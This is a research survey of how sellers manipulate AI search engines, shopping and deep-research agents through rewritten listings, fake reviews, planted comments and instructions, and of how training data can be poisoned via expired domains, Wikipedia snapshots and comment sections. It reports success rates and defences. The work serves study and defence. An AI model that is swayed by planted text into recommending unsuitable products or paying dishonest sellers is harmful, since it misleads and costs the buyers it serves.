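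Advertising and SEO also affect each other. In Berman and Katona's model, the search engine earns less from ads as SEO gets more effective, so it has a commercial reason to fight SEO even where SEO improves the ranking. If it raises its minimum ad price, sites put more effort into SEO and spend money on gaming the ranking that would otherwise have been a transfer to the platform. An AI assistant that sells no place in its answers is an extreme case, because sellers who want to appear there can compete only through content. O'Reilly warned in 2024 that AI companies would eventually be tempted to charge for attention, as Google and Amazon were. If they do, some of the money now spent on GEO may become ad revenue, which would waste fewer resources but could still leave buyers with worse recommendations.

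## Laboratory tests: one seller's text against an AI search engine or shopping agent

The waste in Tullock's contest depends on how much visibility a seller gains from each extra piece of text. This can't be worked out from theory alone, and researchers have tried to measure it since 2023. In a typical experiment, they give a language model a shopping question and a set of product pages, change the text of one page, and count how often that product moves up. Rival sellers' pages stay the same, so these tests measure what the first seller to try a technique can gain.

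### Where the experiments began

*GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) named the practice of rewriting web pages so that AI answers draw on them more. The researchers tried nine kinds of rewrite, such as adding statistics, quotations or citations, and measured how much of an AI answer then drew on the page. Most of their tests used GPT-3.5 with the top five Google results, and a smaller test used the AI search service Perplexity. The best rewrites raised a page's visibility by up to about 40%.

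Three other papers from 2024 looked at product recommendations. Kumar and Lakkaraju tested an open model, Llama 2, on a catalogue of invented coffee machines. Because they had the model's internal weights, they could calculate which characters to add to a machine's description to push it up the list. Pfrommer and colleagues only needed to send queries. One AI model proposed additions to a product page, another ranked the products, and the most effective additions became the starting point for the next round. Text found this way also worked on Perplexity. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr planted instructions on their own web pages and tested them on two deployed services, Bing and Perplexity. They also pointed out that every seller has a reason to attack, although the answers get worse for everyone if all of them do.

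Companies have since replaced all of those models, and the old methods had mixed results when rerun in 2026. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested Aggarwal's nine rewrites on 480 Amazon queries, with GPT-4o mini ranking the products. The rewritten product reached the top three in 7–9% of cases, compared with 7.1% without rewriting. This is consistent with the 40% figure, because a page can supply more of an answer's words without moving up a list, though a seller of blood-pressure monitors probably cares more about its position on the list.

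Kumar and Lakkaraju's method had almost no effect in *GEO-BENCH*, a benchmark by Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) that compares 15 methods under the same conditions. The attacker knew the model's weights but not the platform's exact instructions to it, which is about as much as a real seller could hope to know. Pfrommer's trial-and-error search had the largest average effect of the 15.

### Moving the last product to first place

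Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, report far larger effects from a method they call CORE. They took 200 products in each of 15 categories, collected the ten results Amazon's search returned for each, and had a language model rank those ten. The product to be promoted was always the last of the ten. Without added text, it never reached the top five. With the most effective kind of added text, it came first in 80.3% of cases and reached the top five in 91.4%, averaged over GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3.

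The added text is a step-by-step argument for the product, the same argument written as a customer's review, or a meaningless string of characters. In the main tests, the same AI model drafts the readable text, ranks the ten products and revises the draft until the ranking is close to what the seller wants. The meaningless strings put the product first in only about a third of cases.

CORE never touches the search itself. It adds text to results that Amazon has already returned, so every test starts with the product safely among the ten that the model reads. Jin and colleagues describe what happens next with a simple formula for the chance that the item in position $k$ ends up first:

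$$\log P(\text{item } k \text{ ranks first}) = f(T_k, q) - \lambda k + c .$$

Here $f$ measures how well the item's text $T_k$ suits the query $q$, $\lambda$ is the penalty for each step down the list, and $c$ is a constant. If $\lambda$ were 0.5, the tenth item would have about 1% of the first item's chance even if its text were equally good, since $e^{-4.5}$ is about 0.011. Added text has to raise $f$ enough to make up for the lower position.

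The 80% figure depends heavily on the setting. Yu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on CORE, ran the same kind of attack against GPT-4o mini, with at most five rounds of revision. Arguments put the target first in 33% of cases, and reviews did so in 56%. Their test included web passages as well as products, and some of their targets would have reached the top three without the attack.

GEO-Bench removes more of the differences between experiments. (Aggarwal and colleagues used almost the same name for an unrelated set of queries.) Nimase and colleagues let every item in 83 lists take a turn as the target, which gives 729 targets. They shuffle each list into ten random orders and take the median rank. If $r_b$ is the target's rank before the edit, $r_a$ its rank afterwards and $L$ the length of the list, the gain is

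$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_b - r_a}{L - 1},$$

which equals 1 when an item climbs from last place to first.

On the main test model, Llama 3.1 8B, the trial-and-error search gained 0.179 on average, or about 1.6 places in a list of ten, and moved 24% of targets to first place. A rewrite that combined several styles gained 0.125 without querying the ranking model, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The three methods that used the model's weights gained between 0.013 and 0.031. GPT-4o mini's rankings were harder to change than those of the three open models, and no method gained more than 0.099 on it, which is less than one place in a list of ten.

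These effects are much smaller than CORE's. GEO-Bench did not include CORE, so part of the gap may be real. But Nimase and colleagues also show that the measured gain can depend heavily on the test. They scored the texts from one published method twice, first with that method's own evaluation script and then with theirs, and the average gain fell from 0.25 to 0.05. The two scripts format the model's input, list the products, word the query and order the items differently, and the benchmark doesn't separate the effects of these differences. Gains reported in different papers therefore cannot be compared directly.

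### Can a platform spot the edited text?

The oldest defence looks for text with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts badly. It easily catches meaningless strings, which scored about 1,500 in CORE's tests, but the fake reviews scored about 32, close to the score of about 30 for ordinary listings. People were little better at detecting the reviews. Jin and colleagues asked 20 people to judge samples of each kind, and participants called 18% of the reviews manipulated, against 12% of untouched listings, but they spotted 62% of the step-by-step arguments.

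A platform can instead use a second language model to judge whether each listing was written to influence the ranking. In GEO-Bench, such a judge gave most of the effective edits higher scores than clean text. But a platform has to choose a cut-off score for flagging listings. At the cut-off Nimase and colleagues chose, the judge wrongly flagged 6% of original descriptions and missed 69% of the edits that combined several styles. Those edits kept 0.108 of their 0.125 gain. A filter based on a list of promotional words caught most of the combined-style edits but missed 81% of the edits that added statistics. Using both filters together worked better but flagged 10% of the originals. Even then, one version of the trial-and-error search kept almost half its gain.

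Yu and colleagues give their judge a more specific task. It scores each listing from 0 to 1 on five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, social proof, false urgency, attacks on competitors, and a story that leads the reader to a verdict. The system mostly acts on the highest score, $m$. When $m$ is at least 0.65, the listing gets an overall score of at least

$$b(m) = 0.5 + 0.6\,(m - 0.65),$$

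and the system demotes any listing that scores 0.55 or more. The judge scores in steps of 0.1, so a single device at 0.8 gives 0.59 and triggers demotion, while one at 0.7 gives 0.53 and does not. Text that is moderately persuasive in several ways can get through.

The system caught 90% of CORE's arguments and 96% of its reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. It stopped 449 of the 467 attacks that had moved a product into the top three. On web passages it caught only half of the arguments, perhaps because an argument for an informational page sounds less like a sales pitch.

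A simpler defence is to rewrite every listing in neutral language, or cut them all to 500 characters, before the model ranks them. On a smaller set of 105 successful attacks, rewriting stopped 98, while cutting and the detector each stopped 104. But rewriting pushed 4.0% of honest items out of the top three and cutting pushed out 4.5%, compared with 0.6% for the detector. The detector also identifies which listing the platform should investigate and provides a reason that the seller can dispute.

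Even a 1.2% error rate produces many false flags on a large marketplace. If 1% of a million listings contained this kind of manipulation, the detector would catch about 9,300 of them but also demote about 11,900 honest listings, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

The detector looks for persuasion, so it also often misses text that improves a product's rank without persuading. Listing every conceivable user and setting for a product improved its rank in 17.5% of queries, and the detector caught one such text in 120. Stuffing a listing with keywords was almost as hard to catch. Yu and colleagues report these failures in detail, which makes their other results more credible, but the system is in commercial use at TopCited.ai, which is listed among the paper's affiliations. The same model wrote the attacks, did the ranking and served as the main judge, which may have made the attacks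 easier to recognise, though a check with the larger GPT-4o gave similar results.

### When the promoted product is the wrong one

A rise in the ranking does little harm if the product deserves it. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGEO*, therefore chose products that did not suit the buyer and tested whether a seller could get them recommended anyway. They wrote 600 shopping queries for six kinds of product, from baby monitors to office chairs, and used ChatGPT's shopping research feature to collect candidate products and web sources. Another model, GPT-5.5, listed each buyer's firm requirements $H_q$ and softer preferences. A product with attributes $a_i$ counts as feasible only if it meets every firm requirement:

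$$\phi_q(i) = \prod_{h \in H_q} \mathbf{1}\{h(a_i) = 1\}.$$

The correct ranking puts feasible products first and orders them by how well they meet the softer preferences. The tested models never receive these labels. People checked a sample of 60 cases.

Each test changes one source that the seller controls and keeps every other source truthful. For example, the seller of a meeting-transcription tool may claim on its page that the cheapest plan includes a login feature the buyer needs, while the pricing page shows it does not. In other versions, the seller hides a drawback, disguises its page as an independent buyer's guide, or addresses instructions to the AI system. The comparison group gets a truthful text with the same ten-line layout, so neither length nor format explains the difference in results.

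| Model | Wrong product in top three, truthful text | With manipulated text | With manipulated text and the best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 79.6% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 8.1% | 78.3% | 39.1% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 12.7% | 90.9% | 73.2% |

These figures are averages over eight realistic kinds of manipulation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger and more recent model, was slightly more resistant, but its rate still rose from 4.6% to 72.6%.

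A suitable product usually stayed in the top three. For Gemma, the share of answers that included one fell only from 71% to 68%. The attacks mostly affected the first recommendation, which broke at least one firm requirement in 76% of attacked cases, compared with 17% with truthful text. A careful buyer who compared all three products would often still find a good one, but the audit of real shopping questions showed that many AI answers promote a single favourite.

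Wen and colleagues also traced how SafeGEO's false text affects Gemma's answers. When the evidence in an answer had shifted towards the misleading text, Gemma missed the product's defect 54% of the time, against 7% when it had not. When Gemma missed the defect, the product nearly always entered the top three. Even when Gemma identified the defect, the product still entered the top three 59% of the time.

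These effects are much larger than GEO-Bench's, most likely because the seller in SafeGEO knows what the buyer wants. GEO-Bench's queries only name a type of product, and most of its edits change how a description sounds. In SafeGEO, the false text addresses the exact requirement that the product fails. A real seller cannot see each question in advance, but it can guess the common requirements and claim to meet all of them.

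The researchers tried five defences that a developer could add without retraining the model. The best one makes the model list the evidence for and against each important claim before it ranks anything. This reduced how often the wrong product ranked in the top three by 18 to 39 percentage points. It also improved the overall ranking for Gemma and Qwen, but slightly worsened Devstral's. These results come from attacked cases, so they don't show how the extra step affects ordinary answers. The step also adds processing to every query.

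Telling the model to ignore instructions found in web pages made almost no difference, because most of the manipulated texts contained claims rather than instructions. Asking the model to give reasons and citations for its recommendations doesn't stop it from citing false sources, and in some cases it made the results worse. Gemma's ranking quality fell from 69 to 40 on a 100-point scale, and Qwen recommended the wrong product more often.

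### One comment on a page that agents keep reading

In all the experiments described so far, the manipulated text was already in the model's input. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), from Cornell Tech, also measures how often such text reaches the model. The paper studies agents that run many searches on a question and write a long report with sources. These searches often lead to the same few pages, so an outsider may be able to fool the agent without knowing which searches it will run.

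The team put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source research agents, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the pages retrieved were UGC, more than half of it from Reddit. For a group of related questions $Q$, the team defines how often a page $u$ recurs as

$$\rho(u; Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \mathbf{1}[u \in R(q)],$$

where $R(q)$ is the set of pages that the agent retrieves for question $q$. In at least ten of the eleven topics, every agent retrieved some UGC page for two or more questions. One agent returned to the same product-comparison video for 11 different questions. A seller who can comment on such a page doesn't need to guess anybody's exact wording.

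To avoid changing the real web, the researchers intercepted search results on their way to the agent. Whenever the chosen page turned up, they inserted into its short search extract about 13 words recommending an invented product or business. They recorded three outcomes: whether the altered page reached the agent (exposure), whether the agent's report cited that page (citation), and whether the report named the invented product or business (mention).

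| Agent | Exposure | Citation | Mention | Mention, given exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 55% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 34% | 22% | 38% |

The last column, 38–51%, is the share of reports that name the product, counting only runs where the page turned up. The paper's abstract wrongly describes it as the share that cite the added text. Across all runs, 34–61% of reports cited the page and 22–37% named the product. The seller mostly wants the product named, though a citation may bring the page some visitors.

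Some topics were much easier to manipulate than others. An invented roadside-assistance company did well, while an invented cryptocurrency got into few reports even when agents had read about it. For weight-loss supplements, the agents never retrieved the chosen page, probably because health authorities and similar sites dominate those searches.

Two features of the test favour the attacker. The researchers chose the page that each agent had retrieved most often in earlier runs of the same questions, which a seller would have to identify from outside. They also put the new words directly in the search extract, although a real search engine might quote a different part of the page. A second experiment avoided the second problem by adding about 130 words to the end of whole Reddit threads. The added text made up at most 4% of what the agents retrieved, but they named the product in 30–53% of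 the runs that included an altered thread. The end of a thread is also a poor position, and a comment that attracted votes could move higher.

After a draft of the paper came out, moderators of Reddit communities about supplements said people were already trying such attacks on them. Zhang and colleagues then ran a simulated attack on 460 questions adapted from such communities. The altered text reached the agent in 21.5% of runs, and the invented supplement appeared in 10% of reports. These results are probably a better guide to what one post can do across a varied market, though the 10% rate is still alarming.

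For comparison only, the team counted the sources cited by two commercial services. It did not attack them, because that would have required posting false claims on the real web. User-generated content (UGC) made up 12% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research, and one video about cancelling an internet contract appeared 19 times. In OpenAI's Deep Research, only 3 of 748 citations were UGC. OpenAI's agent may well read more UGC than it cites, but based on these counts Gemini looks like the easier target.

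The obvious defence is to block user-generated content altogether, which stops this attack. When the team did so with Co-STORM, the average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and an automated quality score fell only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues argue that the score doesn't capture what readers value in first-hand accounts. That seems plausible for a question such as how to cancel a contract, but they did not ask readers. Blocking also leaves other routes open, including paid placements on news sites.

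Filtering is gentler but less reliable. The planted sentences read more smoothly than ordinary Reddit comments, so a perplexity filter tends to remove the honest comments and keep the planted ones. Having a language model check every UGC extract would increase model calls by 7–11%, and checking every page would increase them by 33–61%. The study didn't test how many planted comments such a check would catch.

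The team also tried to detect manipulation by comparing finished reports. An attacked report resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on different questions within a topic resembled each other. This comparison is somewhat unfair because reports on different questions naturally differ, and two clean reports on the same question would be a better baseline. Still, a single added recommendation changes so little of a long report that comparing whole reports is unlikely to reveal it.

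### Agents that spend the money

When an agent makes the purchase, a person no longer has the chance to reject a bad recommendation. Allouah and colleagues tested such agents in a mock marketplace called ACES and found that a product's position and ratings strongly swayed their choices. They also had an AI model edit a seller's product description to suit AI buyers, and small changes sometimes won substantial market share. Such edits don't require false claims or hidden instructions, so defences against those would not stop them.

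Microsoft researchers built a fuller market in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). Customers' agents look for restaurants or home-repair firms, exchange messages with agents that represent the businesses, and pay the one they choose. Some businesses cheated by using invented credentials, false claims of popularity or prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all these tactics. GPT-4o resisted the milder tricks, but under strong prompt injection it sent all its payments to the cheating businesses. Two small open models did the same, and were also swayed by invented credentials and false claims of popularity.

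Honest businesses could also gain by replying first, because every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received. This made a fast reply worth 10 to 30 times as much as a better offer. If this carries over to real markets, businesses will spend money on replying faster, which does very little for customers. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are weak evidence about agents on sale now. SafeGEO's results on newer models suggest that false claims remain a problem, though its agents only make recommendations and never pay.

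### From a laboratory success to a sale

For a piece of text to win a sale, it has to reach the AI system, change the answer and then change what the buyer does:

$$P(\text{sale}) = P(\text{exposure}) \times P(\text{mention} \mid \text{exposure}) \times P(\text{purchase} \mid \text{mention}).$$

Most laboratory tests ensure that the model sees the seller's text, and don't measure whether its recommendation changes what people buy. The Cornell Tech study measures how often the agents see the text. For supplements, they named the product in 46.5% of the runs in which they saw the text, but in only 10% of all runs. If CORE's 80% held in a market where a product reached the model for one question in five, the product would come first in 16% of answers. CORE's targets were also already in Amazon's top ten, which most products never reach. The effect on sales would be smaller still, because some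 buyers ignore the recommendation and others would have bought the product anyway. None of the experiments with AI search had real customers.

Search systems often use a smaller model to choose which pages the language model receives, and an edit that works on the language model can make a page less likely to be chosen. Nimase and colleagues tested their edits on one such smaller model. Adding quotations to a product's description raised its rank with all four language models but lowered it with the smaller one. In a full search system, the same quotations might keep the page from reaching the language model at all.

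Planted text may also disappear before anyone asks the question. Moderators delete posts, and search engines take time to index new ones and may later drop the page. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how long a planted comment survives. But a seller can post again or in several places. When the team altered three pages per topic instead of one, mentions rose to between 33% and 46% of all runs.

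Rivals can also respond, but most of these experiments don't allow for that. In a small test in CORE, Jin and colleagues added a different kind of optimised text to each of the top three products. The product with the fake review won first place in 71–75% of cases when it came first in the search results, but in only 27–30% when it came third and the product with the step-by-step argument came first. The product with the meaningless string rarely won from any position. Between the two products with readable text, the winner again depended heavily on the original search order.

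## Simulations in which many sellers optimise at once

A seller who finds a rewrite that works can't keep it secret for long, because it is on a public web page that rivals can copy. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the advantage remains once rivals copy the rewrite. They gathered about 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents in six domains. An AI model recommends items in three of them (retail products, video games and books) and answers questions in the other three (web questions, news and debates). They counted how many places earlier the model cited a document after it was rewritten.

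Most rewrites did very little even when only one seller used them. With GPT-4o mini, only three of 54 combinations of method and domain gave a statistically significant gain. Adding a summary for the AI reader at the top of the page moved retail products up by 0.36 places on average and video games by 0.24. A blend of seven stylistic changes moved retail products up by 0.18. No method worked reliably for question answering, or at all with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Individual results varied widely. The summary left 61% of retail products where they were, raised 26% and lowered 13%.

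Moving a document to the front of the retrieved material had a far larger effect, from 0.70 places in news to 2.77 in retail. Puerto and colleagues conclude that traditional SEO still matters most, but they did no SEO in this test. A real seller has to win the first position from rivals, so the 2.77 figure measures the benefit of being first and is little guide to the return on competing for it.

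As more of the ten sellers adopted a method, the average gain per adopter shrank towards zero. The end point is mostly arithmetic, since ten sellers cannot all move up the same list. Suppose adopters always end up $D$ places ahead of non-adopters on average, and a share $\alpha$ of sellers adopt. Then

$$\text{adopter's gain} = (1-\alpha)D, \qquad \text{non-adopter's loss} = \alpha D .$$

If a lone adopter among ten gains 0.36 places, $D$ is 0.4. With five adopters, each gains 0.2 and each of the others loses 0.2. With nine, each gains only 0.04 and the one holdout loses 0.36. The adopters' gain can therefore disappear while the incentive to adopt stays just as strong, which is also why firms in Tullock's contest keep spending.

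Tests therefore need to track the pages that nobody rewrote. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of the field, recommends measuring both rewritten and untouched pages at several levels of adoption. Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vacuum*, come close to this. They gave a model five documents per query and rewrote between none and four of the target page's rivals. An untouched page supplied 20% of the answer, weighted by position, when nobody optimised, and 18% on average across all levels of adoption. When all four rivals had optimised, a target page rewritten with any single method supplied less than the 20% it would have supplied if nobody had optimised.

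Sourirajan and colleagues also trained a small model to read the rival pages and choose a combination of rewrites in response. Pages rewritten this way started with about 33% of the answer and lost only 11.4% of that share as rivals optimised. But the rivals in this test never used the new method. If all five sellers used it, their average share would return to 20%. The method also changed pages substantially. Their faithfulness score, given by a language model, fell from 8.3 to 4.9, though any departure from the original lowers this score, including true additions.

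### Twenty rounds of copying the winning features

Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, let sellers keep adapting for 20 rounds. They started with documents from C-SEO Bench, using 20 queries per domain and 5–10 documents per query. The simulation has four steps:

1. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks the documents for each query five times, in shuffled order, and the simulation averages the results.
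2. A statistical model compares the top 10% of documents with the rest on 25 features, such as length, headings and the density of statistics. It picks the five features that best separate the winners and takes the winners' average on each as a target.
3. GPT-5.4 mini rewrites about 29% of the losing documents towards those targets, with instructions to preserve the facts and invent nothing. The winners stay as they are.
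4. Every five rounds, Claude Haiku 4.5 scores all the documents from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

Moving towards the winning profile is built into the simulation, so it isn't a finding. Gao and colleagues instead ask whether documents close to that profile are also good ones:

$$\rho_t = \text{Spearman}\big(-\text{distance from winning profile},\ \text{judged quality}\big).$$

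Spearman's correlation compares two orderings. It is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Domain | Correlation at start | Correlation after 20 rounds | Quality at start | Quality after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
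| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

The correlation fell in every domain, by 0.068 on average, ranging from 0.018 in Books to 0.107 in Web. Average quality barely changed, from 2.82 to 2.79. If each domain were equally likely to rise or fall, all six would fall by chance only once in 64 times, so the direction is probably real. The size of the drop is much less certain, because the correlations were weak from the start and fluctuated. In News, the correlation was 0.191 after 15 rounds, higher than at the beginning.

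Two controls test whether rewriting alone could explain the decline. In the random-target control, the same model rewrites documents towards randomly chosen features. The correlation changed by +0.001 in Retail, +0.014 in Debate and −0.036 in News, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 in the main runs. These results support the claim that imitating the winners causes most of the decline, but the Debate comparison is weak because its control runs started at a correlation of only 0.009, against 0.104 in the main runs.

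In the no-rewrite control, the ranking repeats but the documents stay fixed, so, as expected, their similarity to one another did not change. Gao and colleagues don't report whether the correlation also drifted in this control, which would have been more useful to know.

They call the decline "quality-ranking divergence", which slightly overstates the evidence. The correlation uses closeness to a profile of five features, but the ranking model uses the whole text and may capture quality that those features miss. The ranking model also never changes, whereas a real search engine would change in response to 20 rounds of gaming. The simulated creators get an unusually clean signal and react only to the latest ranking, without planning ahead or anticipating rivals. The quality scores come from an AI judge, and they correlated only moderately (0.58) with those of three human raters on a sample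 of 60 documents.

### How a ranking can get worse while the pages do not

Suppose ten sites review blood-pressure monitors. Five reviews are good, with a quality of 4, and five are poor, with a quality of 2. Four of the good ones and one of the poor ones include a comparison table, and the search engine ranks pages with tables first. A reader who opens one of those five top-ranked pages at random gets a review of quality 3.6 on average.

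Now the other five sites add tables. No review has become worse, and the average across all ten is still 3. But the search engine can no longer use tables to find the good reviews, so the reader's average falls from 3.6 to 3. The loss comes entirely from worse selection, in line with Frankel and Kartik's theory of gamed scores.

CHASE shows some signs that the winning features become a poorer guide to quality. It has no buyers, so it can't show whether anyone then chooses worse products. The nearest measure is how well the AI's final answers served the query. In the Web domain, the share of a checklist that the answers covered fell by about 15 percentage points. In the other five domains, the corresponding measure changed by about 3 points or less.

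### What people and AI publishers copy

Creators in CHASE see only a list of target features, whereas students in contests at the Technion, an Israeli university, see the winning pages themselves. In *Ranking-Incentivized Document Manipulations for Multiple Queries* (Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024), 84 students competed for ten rounds on 30 topics, each represented by three queries. They wrote up to 150 words per topic and earned bonus marks for ranking well. They saw the previous round's documents and rankings but did not know how the ranking worked.

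Losing documents gradually came to resemble winning ones under each of two ranking systems. Some contests allowed generative AI tools, and students often gave them a winning document to work from, but documents written with AI resembled the previous round's documents less than those written without it did. At least four of five raters judged 71% of the documents written with AI valid (neither spam nor stuffed with keywords), compared with 61% of those written without it.

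Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025), in *CSP*, ran 30-round contests in which AI models did all the writing. The competitors were copies of a small language model that differed only in an assigned persona, such as an English teacher or a professional editor. Their documents were more alike than those from an earlier seven-round contest between students. With Google's Gemma 2, only about half the documents in a ranking were still distinct by the end. Nachimovsky's result probably differed because students bring their own ideas and prompts to an AI tool, while copies of one model given the same instructions tend to write the same thing.

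Identical tools also evened out the results. The best player in each student contest won 2.6 times its fair share of rounds, compared with 1.4 times in the AI contests. Raters scored the AI publishers' top-ranked documents between 2.3 and 2.7 out of 3 for quality, with no clear trend over the rounds, and scored the students' at about 2.1. The pages again became more alike without becoming clearly worse. Better tools can restore an advantage for a while. *RLRF* (2025) reports that AI publishers trained on a ranking system's feedback beat those that only see a few examples.

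### Whether the race ever ends

Nachimovsky and colleagues prove that when publishers compete for several queries at once, there may be no stable outcome. Suppose two sellers of blood-pressure monitors compete for three queries, about accuracy, price and ease of use. A page's ranking for a query improves as it devotes more of its text to that query, and peaks at 60%.

Seller A devotes 60% of its monitor's page to accuracy and 40% to price. Seller B responds with 60% on price and 40% on ease of use, and wins the price and ease-of-use queries. A then switches to 60% on ease of use and 40% on accuracy, and wins the ease-of-use and accuracy queries. B's best reply is A's original page, so the cycle repeats. Both sellers keep paying for rewrites, and readers learn nothing new about the monitors.

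AI search makes the problem harder because the answer itself changes when the pages do. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, model a publisher's payoff as

$$u_i = r_i - \lambda_i d_i ,$$

where $r_i$ is its share of the credit in the answer, $d_i$ is how far its page has moved from what it originally wanted to publish, and $\lambda_i$ is the cost of moving. They simulated five publishers who took turns making any change that raised their payoff. When the page closest to the answer got all the credit, the publishers almost never settled down. When credit rose smoothly with closeness, they settled in every run in which the system used all five pages. They settled less often when it used only a few, as real AI search does.

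A stable market isn't necessarily better for users. In most of these simulations, the unstable winner-takes-all rule gave the most relevant answers and citations, but publishers did worst under it because they strayed furthest from their original content. In *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification*, Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) show that two common ways of diversifying search results can also prevent stability, leaving publishers rewriting forever. They also design ranking rules that avoid this.

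In *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated an AI agent that chooses which of 100 websites to query after reading only a short profile that each site has written about itself. They replayed real search requests over 60 days and let ten of the sites keep revising their profiles. Those ten gained 48.6% more exposure, while the quality of the agent's choices fell from 51.9 to 50.7 on a 100-point scale. The profiles barely changed over the last 20 days, so the market had more or less settled, with many profiles making claims that the sites' documents did not support. The extra exposure is only a transfer from other sites, so by Tullock's accounting the loss is the 1.25-point drop in quality plus whatever the rewriting cost.

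Their remedy is for the platform to record whether each site's documents ended up in the final answer. Sites that proved useful for similar requests get a note on their profile. A site that has revised its profile is skipped if the agent has picked it at least twice for similar requests and never cited it. Quality rose to 52.8, above its level before anyone optimised, and the ten sites kept about 90% of their extra exposure. The share of unsupported claims in their profiles fell by 44%, since such claims no longer won them as many requests. But the same 100 sites stayed in the market throughout, so the simulation doesn't show how a good new site with no record would fare.

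## Experiments on poisoned training data

In the simulations described so far, sellers only change what a system reads when it answers. They can also try to change the data it learns from. Researchers first studied this in recommender systems, the software that shops use to suggest products to each customer.

### Fake profiles in recommender systems

A recommender system learns from customers' purchases and ratings, so anyone with an account can add to its training data. Researchers call it "shilling" when a seller creates fake profiles to promote a product.

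One simple design predicts a customer's rating from the ratings of similar customers. Suppose Ann has never tried a certain blood-pressure monitor:

| Customer | Kettle | Scales | Thermometer | Similarity to Ann | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 2 | 4 | | ? |
| Ben | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Cy | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.60 | 3 |
| Dee | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Each fake | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 5 |

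Similarity here is $s = 1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the average gap between a customer's ratings and Ann's. The prediction is the average of the other customers' ratings $r_v$ of the monitor, weighted by similarity:

$$\hat r = \frac{\sum_v s_v r_v}{\sum_v s_v}.$$

From the three real customers' ratings, the system predicts 2.3. One fake profile raises the prediction to 3.1, and a second raises it to 3.5. If the system predicts 3.4 for a rival's monitor, two fake profiles are enough to rank the seller's monitor above it. The seller doesn't need to know anything about Ann, because each fake profile gives the other products their average rating, rounded.

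Many systems count only the most similar customers, which can help the attacker. If this system used the three most similar, they would be Ben and the two fakes, and the prediction would be 4.0. The more honest ratings a product has, the more fakes it takes to change its score. With 100 customers like Ben, 100 like Cy and 100 like Dee, the seller would need 166 fakes to raise the prediction above 3.4. New products have few honest ratings, so they need the fewest fakes to promote.

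In 2004, Shyong Lam and John Riedl tested attacks like this on movie ratings and found that systems that compare customers were easier to manipulate than systems that compare products. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) covers more sophisticated attacks. Li and colleagues (2016) calculated which fake ratings would do the most damage if the attacker knew exactly how the system learns. Lin and colleagues (2020) modelled fake profiles on those of real customers to make them harder to spot. Many detectors look for groups of accounts that are too similar, so they would easily catch the identical fakes in the table but have more trouble with varied ones.

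### Getting into a web-scale dataset

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns from an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. In instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of example questions and answers. In preference training, it learns which of two answers is better. Of all this training data, sellers can most easily influence the web text.

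Publishers of large image datasets often release a list of web addresses and captions instead of the pictures themselves. Some of the addresses expire, and whoever buys them controls what later users download. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M, two popular datasets. In a test, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy and could then make a model trained on it misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

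Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its articles on a predictable schedule. A false edit made just before an article is copied stays in that copy even if editors remove it from the site minutes later. They estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of the English articles, leaving aside account bans and limits on editing.

Six of the image datasets now come with digital fingerprints that reveal any change to a picture. But strict checking also rejects images with harmless changes. In one older dataset, 2.9 million images were still online but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly, and many of the rest had probably been resized or re-encoded.

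For text, a seller can use comment sections. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that an attempt to comment on a randomly chosen page ends up in pretraining data:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013.$$

Only 3.4% of the pages had comments. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that remove low-quality pages. Online advertisements failed as a route into the training data because the text that crawlers save does not include their content. Graf and colleagues simulated this on saved pages with one openly published set of filters, so the rate could be quite different at a commercial developer.

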